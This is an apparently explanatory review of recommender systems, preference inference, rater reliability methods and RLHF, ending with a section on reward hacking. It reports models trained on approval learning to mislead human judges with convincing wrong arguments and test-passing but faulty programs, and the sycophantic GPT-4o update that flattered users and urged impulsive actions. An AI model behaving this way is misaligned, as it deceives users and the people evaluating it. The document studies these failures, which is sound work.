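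In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, new items appeared and every user picked one item based on their own taste and the item's place in the list. The simulation compared several recommenders, including one that ranked items by popularity, one that used patterns in who had chosen what, a random one, and an ideal one that had access to everyone's true tastes. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen.

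When the systems trained only once, users became slightly more alike, then gradually returned to the level of similarity seen under ideal recommendations. When the systems retrained every round, all except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, but users did not like their items correspondingly more. The users who benefited least had generally become most like their nearest neighbor. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the similarity and increased the benefit.

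The simulation is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is in practice. The simulated users already knew, on average, 98% of how much they would enjoy each item, so a recommender had little to offer them, whereas real listeners often use one to find music they have never heard of.

Evidence from real platforms is harder to interpret. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, found that Twitter's ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by 88%. A feedback loop would produce this result, but the researchers counted likes weeks after publication, so some tweets may have had no likes because the ranking hid them, and others because they were dull.

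Several studies have looked for effects on users' opinions and found little. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps. It also cites research on YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which weakens the popular theory that recommendations lead them there. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusion of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms that changes in ranking seldom affect satisfaction, well-being or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect.

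These findings are evidence against large, quick effects on individuals. They are less informative about slow effects on everyone, because the experiments change which posts some users see, while everyone's feed still draws on the same supply of posts. If writers have learned from ranking that anger gets attention, people with a chronological feed also read angrier posts, so comparing them with people who have a ranked feed won't reveal the change.

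### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking by engagement (clicks, likes, replies and similar actions) gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order, without ads. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning and its hostility toward the other side, and said how it made them feel about their political opponents.

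The table compares the algorithm's choices with the chronological ones. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
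| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. By revealed preference, the ranking was a clear success, but participants rated the algorithm's choices as barely better overall and its political choices as worse.

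Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as before. Giving people what they say they want may make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided. With only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, the researchers could not test whether people would have welcomed politer tweets from the other side.

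The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. Quick survey answers can also differ from considered preferences, because people may claim a taste for serious news that they don't have. But that would not easily explain why they preferred other political tweets from accounts they chose to follow over the political tweets the algorithm selected.

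More recent work suggests that replies may be part of the cause. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values and used a language model to label the values in the posts they could have seen. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs, at −0.15. The mismatch was clearer for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

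Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched poorly, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may be shown more posts to argue with. The study did not test whether arguing causes people to see more such posts, and its data on personal engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people.

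### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a platform could produce these results even if it cared only about its users' welfare and not about advertising revenue. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

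Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. The user goes through a stream of items, such as short videos.

- Each item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self until that self has had enough. After each item, the chance that it still wants more is $q$.
- Every item takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, which is worth $W$.
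- With probability $p$, an item also appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self can stop only when this doesn't happen.

A session therefore has a useful part, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and a wasted part, which lasts $p/(1-p)$. The expected length $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

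The user knows roughly what a visit is worth and stays away if $S$ would be negative. Suppose $v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, and the platform gradually makes its videos harder to stop watching.

| Pull on the impulsive self, $p$ | Session length, $T$ | Net benefit, $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Any higher | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

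A platform that maximizes session length stops when sessions reach 20 items, where the user gets no benefit. If it goes any further, its most engaged user suddenly leaves. If it had instead made the videos interesting for longer, raising $q$ to 0.95 and leaving $p$ at 0, sessions would also have lasted 20 items, but with a benefit of 20. The platform can't use session length to tell these cases apart.

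Content that appeals to impulse isn't always bad in this model. If funnier videos are both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model may be too optimistic, because it assumes that users correctly predict how long they will get stuck watching. A user who underestimates this will keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

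### Surveys and "not interested" buttons

Platforms try to learn users' considered preferences by asking them. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube has asked what they thought of a video. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using surveys about individual items. Few users answer these surveys, so developers train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said, then use the prediction as one term in the ranking score.

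Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of clicking on the photo gallery and a 10% chance of rating it worth their time in a survey. For the investigation, the chances are 10% and 60%. Ranking by clicks puts the gallery first. If the developer adds half the chance of a favorable survey rating to the chance of a click, the gallery scores 0.35 and the investigation 0.40, so the investigation comes first.

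The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They can still improve a feed on average over many rankings, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one video. Surveys do have the advantage that the platform can choose respondents at random, whereas clicks come disproportionately from the most active users.

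"Not interested," "see less" and mute buttons let users object without waiting for a survey. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use such controls, but that the responses agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Developers can infer very little from an unused button, since most people who dislike a video just scroll past it.

Platforms can also learn what people want by running longer experiments. Facebook removed some quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and begun to rise after three months. Platforms typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks, which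 is long enough to measure the extra clicks but too short to see people leave.

### Can behavior alone separate goals from mistakes?

All these methods assume that some evidence, such as a survey answer or a decision to quit, reflects what people want better than a click does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

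1. **Behavior has two hidden causes.** One is the person's goals. The other is their planner, which is whatever turns goals into actions, including all their biases and blunders.
2. **Observation reveals only the behavior.** This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. **Any goals fit any behavior.** For any set of goals, there is some planner, however strange, that would turn them into exactly these actions.
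4. **Simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation.** Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, and here some absurd theories are about as simple as any. One is that the reader has no goals and just acts this way. Another is that the reader's only goal is to do exactly what they do at each moment, and they are perfectly rational. A third is that they want to avoid doing exactly that, and fail every time.
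5. **The sensible explanation is more complicated.** It has to specify which biases people have, how strong they are and when they apply.

The absurd theories are simple because each adds little to a description of the behavior, and any theory that predicts the behavior must contain roughly as much information as that description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, so the fourth premise holds only for languages they consider reasonable.

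The fifth premise is the least secure because it is a conjecture, but the argument doesn't need it. If we reverse all the goals in the sensible theory and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The new theory predicts the same behavior and is barely longer than the old one. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the reader who finished the gallery wanted to see it or avoid it.

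Asking readers about their choices does not solve this problem if the developer treats their answers as more behavior to interpret. A reader who says "I regret that" might be lying, or might always say the opposite of what they want. The answer helps only if the developer assumes that people's calm judgments about their own choices are usually sincere and roughly right.

That is a modest assumption, and the usual reply to the argument is that modest assumptions are enough. Armstrong and Mindermann largely agree. They hope that a few assumptions about goals and planners will let observers infer the rest from data, and they cite work on inferring a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as impatience. They also point out that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some such assumptions.

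Evidence about how a person decides can also help show what they want. In one example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want Bob's money and think her hand is better, or want to flatter Bob by losing and think his is better. The call is the same either way, but the steps by which she reached it would show which explanation is right, though an observer would still have to know what those steps meant to her.

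For recommender systems, the assumption about how clicks relate to what people want matters more than the number of clicks. Jeon and colleagues' formula assumes that people are more likely to choose better options, which implies that the regretful reader probably wanted the gallery. Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows that the reader clicked on impulse. More clicks of the same kind would not settle which is right, but a small survey could, if the developer is willing to trust the answers.

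### Users who train their feeds

Many people decide whether to click based on what they expect the system to show them next, as well as on their reaction to the item itself. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a custom music player. The researchers recruited 750 people and analyzed the behavior of 657. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, told others that it would pay more attention to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The songs in both sessions were actually random, so any difference in behavior came from what people believed.

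Those who had heard about likes and dislikes used the buttons 1.9 times as much as those who had heard about listening time. They might have done so only because they took the description as a hint about what the researchers wanted. But in a second comparison, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the public's taste. The two halves behaved differently on almost every measure, which is hard to explain unless people were trying to influence their own recommendations.

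In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored songs or posts they liked so that the system wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. The share may be somewhat inflated, because the question gave examples of such tricks.

These users are strategic teachers, but their strategy can make the data more truthful about what they want recommended. Someone who skips a guilty pleasure because they don't want a week of similar songs is acting on a considered preference. A developer would be right to infer that this person doesn't want more songs like it, but wrong to infer that they dislike the song. That mistake can also affect other listeners, because in a shared model the skip counts against the song for people with similar taste.

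Strategic behavior also makes old data a poor guide to how people will use a new system. If a music service switches from counting likes to counting listening time, listeners who learn of the change may let a favorite band's dull song play to the end, when before they would have clicked "like" and skipped the rest. Their taste has not changed, but a model trained on their earlier behavior would now infer it incorrectly.

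## Paid raters: disagreement, shared mistakes and estimated reliability

A chatbot developer can also pay people to judge the chatbot's answers. Their choices are much easier to interpret than users' clicks and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. But raters often disagree, and the developer rarely has an answer key to show who is right.

### From crowdworkers to specialists and AI raters

To train InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants took a test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote ideal answers and ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt.

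Anthropic was less selective about its early raters, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited experienced US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with its models and choose the better of two replies at each turn. About 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic spot-checked the workers' writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, but did not screen them on their choices. It also let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

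Raters now get more detailed instructions. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each prompt, they summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several responses. Their work includes training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human. The summary can show whether a strange rating came from misreading the request. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

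Developers have also turned to specialists because chatbots trained on general ratings had learned to sound clever but were still unreliable, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). A program can test code but not a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in such fields. The Chinese feature follows Katya, a writer who lost her marketing work to AI and joined a project run by the data company Mercor. She wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of what made each answer ideal. A single task took hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training.

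Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do this kind of work. Conditions are often worse in lower-paid data work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, reports a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of the workers who got a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

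Language models now do some of the rating too. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with MTurk workers at labeling tweets and news articles by topic, stance and similar features. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate and cost about a thirtieth as much. Its labels were also more consistent than those of trained research assistants, but this is weak evidence of quality because two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) notes that most such comparisons involve simple labels rather than complex judgment, which developers still pay specialists for.

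A developer can also have a model suggest a label and a person check it, but the person's judgment may then depend partly on the model's. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of teaching slides for survey researchers, warns that this setup can cause automation bias, where people accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%, so the test did not clearly make raters more consistent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which may have been harder than most.

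These figures are less impressive than they look, because two people flipping coins agree half the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 72.6% then means each rater is right about 84% of the time. The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers means each was right about 75% of the time if the two groups were equally accurate. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time.

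Newer agreement figures vary with the task as much as with the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.63 between different students' verdicts on whether programs were correct. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) reported how well a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with human annotators about whether someone had used ChatGPT to complete an online task. The model scored 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. InstructGPT's 72.6% would be about 0.45 on this scale, but its raters were judging which answer was better, which is partly a matter of taste, unlike the factual question of whether someone used ChatGPT.

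### Error or taste?

Suppose 60 of 100 raters like short answers and 40 like long ones. Two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Two raters who each independently have a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right also agree 52% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether raters have different preferences or are making mistakes.

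Asking the same people again separates these two cases. Someone who likes short answers will choose the short one again, while a rater who is 60% accurate through carelessness will often contradict their earlier choice. But a rater with a firm false belief will also make the same choice again. To tell a false belief from a taste, the developer can give the rater more time and a reliable source. Seeing the official count of presidential electors may change a rater's mind about which answer is correct, but it gives them no reason to start preferring long answers.

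The distinction between error and taste matters because only an error implies that there is a right answer. A reward model fitted to the 60–40 split scores short answers about 0.4 points higher, just as it would if everyone slightly preferred them. A chatbot trained to maximize that score will then give short answers to everybody, including the 40% who dislike them.

Detailed criteria make raters more consistent on both kinds of question, but on matters of taste they do this by replacing the raters' preferences with those of whoever wrote the criteria. They can also introduce systematic errors. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was why the model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions.

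### The Dawid–Skene method

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. The method requires several raters to judge the same items, and it assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters make their mistakes independently.

1. Start from the votes. If two of three raters say A, give A a probability of two thirds.
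2. Treat these probabilities as a provisional answer key and use them to fill in a label table for each rater. A rater who said A on this item gets credit for two thirds of a right answer and one third of a wrong one. Also work out how common each answer is overall.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer to each item. Raters with better tables now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

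The formula for step 3 is

$$P(\text{true answer is } t) \propto \pi_t \prod_k T_k(t, \ell_k)$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of items whose true answer is $t$, $\ell_k$ is rater $k$'s answer, and $T_k(t, \ell_k)$ is the probability, from that rater's table, of answering $\ell_k$ when the true answer is $t$.

Suppose one rater with an accuracy of 0.9 says A, two raters with an accuracy of 0.6 each say B, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. Either the first rater is right and the other two are wrong, or the reverse.

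$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.036} = 4$$

A is four times as likely as B, or 80% likely, even though the majority chose B. At these accuracies, it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one.

It may seem circular to judge raters by answers that come from the same raters. The method can work because a good rater agrees with everyone else more often than poor raters agree with one another. In this example, the strong rater agrees with each weak one on 58% of items, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of items on which raters $i$ and $j$ agree, and each rater is equally accurate on both answers, then

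$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1} = \frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04} = 0.64$$

So $2p_1 - 1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first rater's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1. We can't tell which from the agreement rates, because they would be the same if every rater reversed every answer. Dawid and Skene's method chooses between the two by starting from the raters' votes, which in effect assumes that raters are mostly right.

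Weak raters also make the estimate imprecise. Even with 10,000 items, sampling error in the 52% figure could put the first rater's estimated accuracy from about 0.86 to 0.96.

### Trust weights that can be negative

If each comparison goes to only one rater, there are no shared items on which to count agreements. A reward model can still connect the raters, because it scores every output on one scale and so predicts what each of them should have chosen. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this to estimate a trust weight for each rater. They add the weight $\alpha_k$ to the usual Bradley–Terry formula:

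$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores two points more than B. A rater with a weight of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, a rater with a weight of 0 chooses A half the time, and a rater with a weight of −1 chooses A only 12% of the time. When the rater with a weight of −1 chooses B, training therefore raises A's score. This lets the developer use the constant liar's ratings without knowing in advance who is lying.

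The training program adjusts the scores and the weights together. As with Dawid–Skene, reversing every score and every weight would leave all the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues address this by initially trusting every rater equally and giving every output the same score. The first adjustment is then roughly an unweighted vote, which sets the direction of the scores. After that, the weights rise for raters who agree with the scores, move toward zero for random raters and become negative for raters who consistently disagree.

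The first test used artificial data from four simulated raters, with 200 runs for each mixture. The method got the direction of the scores right in every run with three reliable raters and one random or reversed one, but wrong in every run with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. When the scores started from large random values, it found the right direction in only 18% of runs with one random rater and 36% with one reversed rater. In a larger test covering every mixture of ten raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but only about half the time when there were equal numbers of each.

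Next they used the learned scores to train simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters always gave reversed ratings. No two raters judged the same pair. The robot succeeded about 85% of the time with trust weights and almost never without them. A method that filters out suspicious individual comparisons succeeded about half as often as the weighted method. In a walking task, an opponent was often more useful than a random rater. With two reliable raters, two random ones and one opponent, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons, compared with 263 when the fifth rater was random too. A Dawid–Skene version of the same reward model learned the walking task more slowly and ended with a lower score.

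All these raters were simulated, and each was reliable, random or reversed throughout. Real people are less consistent. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. A signed weight could still extract some information from this person's ratings, because they would be wrong more often than right. But Hosseini and colleagues found that when an adversarial rater sometimes gave honest ratings, the method mostly reduced that rater's weight instead of reversing it. A single number per rater also can't describe someone who judges code well and poetry badly.

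Negative weights are dangerous when raters differ in taste. If 60 raters like short answers and 40 like long ones, the method can assign negative weights to the 40 and count their votes for long answers as votes for short ones. The reward model would then be trained as if all 100 raters preferred short answers. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override legitimate minority views, and say that it suits only raters who share an objective.

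### When most raters make the same mistake

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement fail when raters make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, suppose the two weaker raters share a misconception. Each is still right 60% of the time, but they now agree on 80% of items instead of 52%, because they tend to be wrong on the same ones. The formula then estimates the strong rater's accuracy at 60% and the weak raters' at 89%. When the strong rater says A and the other two say B, the method gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favor of B, even though A is more than five times as likely as B to be correct.

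One well-documented mistake that raters share is rewarding a confident manner. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), who showed that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful and could have checked each link with one click.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also shows what a reward model can learn from such choices. In one test, its reward model compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web. The other was detailed and fluent but gave the number of electors as 270 (it is 538) and the number needed to win as 250 (it is 270). The reward model strongly preferred the second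 answer. This was its worst mistake on the test, where it chose correctly 86% of the time, and its three most confident errors were all of this kind. People wrote these answers for the test, so the answers may have been unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### RLHF and convincing wrong answers

RLHF can make a shared weakness worse, because it trains the chatbot toward whatever raters approve of. If most raters accept quotations without checking them, answers with invented quotations consistently earn higher rewards.

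Wen and colleagues tested this with small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers applied RLHF, then paid people to judge the output for 250 questions per task without telling them which version of the model had produced it. The first task had 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. All the judges earned more for correct verdicts.

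For the passage task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
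| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. They were not simply trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

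The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. The programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on writing a few simple tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

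Three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words, so careful raters with more time would probably do better. But the union survey suggests that many paid raters also have too little time. For programs, the training reward came from an automatic substitute for raters that checked only the two simplest tests. It agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another. The models were also small by today's standards, and a stronger model might have learned to solve more of the problems instead. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

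Neither more raters of the same kind nor Dawid–Skene can correct these shared mistakes, so the developer needs some verdicts from people with the time and knowledge to check the answer properly. Wen and colleagues' answer key for the passages came from three to five people with no time limit.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. The first widely cited estimate of how often this happens came from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for which Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid MTurk workers to summarize scientific abstracts. From keystroke records and a program that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They doubted that the figure would hold for other tasks, because summarizing is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A follow-up on the research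 platform Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that asking people not to use AI, or making the text harder to copy, reduced AI use but did not end it.

Later estimates vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk, mainly because people had pasted in their answers. They could not confirm these suspicions, and each group had only about 50 people. When they asked another Prolific group not to use AI, they suspected no cases. Some accounts may have no person behind them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of MTurk responses but were rare elsewhere.

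The most direct and most reassuring measurement so far comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68.4% had used it on a task at least once, they used it for only 1% of submissions, and that share did not rise over the period. Only 21 workers accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. The true share of chatbot-assisted work could be higher, because most of the workers also used other chatbots and the study did not have those records. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, because the study left out people who used ChatGPT less than weekly.

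Prolific is one of the better platforms, and most of its tasks are research studies. The share may differ among contractors who spend whole days rating chatbot answers. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that people used AI "all the time" and that companies often dismissed them for it. Futurism relays a Mercor spokeswoman's statement that some of the company's contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. Mercor forbids this and says it removes anyone it catches. These accounts show that some professional raters use AI, but not how many.

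If many raters consult the same chatbot, the developer is in effect paying for the same opinion many times. These raters will agree with one another unusually often, like the two weak raters with a shared misconception, so a method based on agreement may rank them as the most reliable in the pool. They also pass on the chatbot's faults. If the chatbot favors fluent, confident prose when comparing two answers, the developer then trains that bias into the next model as a human preference.

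Buyers therefore can't treat high agreement as proof that data sold as human came from people. They need evidence of how the raters worked, and the usual checks are weak. Prolific's AI-detection tool covers only open-ended text, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI, they approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use detection software, which is described as unreliable in their instructions. They look instead for a pattern of signs, such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many tasks, which makes sense because a few people cause most of the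 problem. Leaving out the top 5% of users cut the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%.

AI help does not always make the data worse, since a chatbot may well answer a factual question more accurately than the person who consulted it. But 55.1% of the assisted submissions used ChatGPT for a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or a preference. A chatbot's answer is no substitute there, because the researcher was paying to find out what that person thought.

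## When the learner exploits its teachers: training on users' approval

A chatbot can get more approval by giving better answers, but also by flattering its users or hiding its failures. A system exploits its teachers when training on their approval teaches it to raise their ratings without giving them what they need. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what the developer wanted the measure to capture. The best-known form in chatbots is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting evaluators' quirks to make answers look preferable instead of improving them.

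The teachers in this case are sincere, whereas malicious teachers want the system to get worse. Exploitation also differs from rater error, which exists before the system acts. A person who enjoys flattery will overrate a flattering answer whenever one turns up. Exploitation begins when training makes such answers more common. Suppose a chatbot's users react to its answers like this:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers before training | Users who approve |
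|---|---|---|
| Useful | 60% | 70% |
| Poor | 39% | 10% |
| Poor but flattering | 1% | 90% |

Users give a thumbs-up to about 47% of answers, and fewer than 2% of those approved answers are flattering. A developer who checked a sample of them would probably not notice a problem with flattery. But users approve 90% of the answers from a chatbot that always flatters, compared with 70% from one that is always useful. If training fully maximizes approval, the useful answers disappear, even though users judge exactly as they did before. In Wen and colleagues' study, RLHF produced convincing wrong answers in the same way, and paid raters approved them.

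### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged in a fuller account that the model also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

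OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

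Changes to the reward can pass when tested separately but fail when combined. Suppose the main reward subtracts 2 points from a flattering answer, one change adds 1.5 points, and another adds 1. With either change alone, a flattering answer still loses points, so training discourages flattery. With both, it gains half a point, so training encourages flattery.

OpenAI's standard test sets generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. Users' liking for flattery had probably helped the new version in the A/B test.

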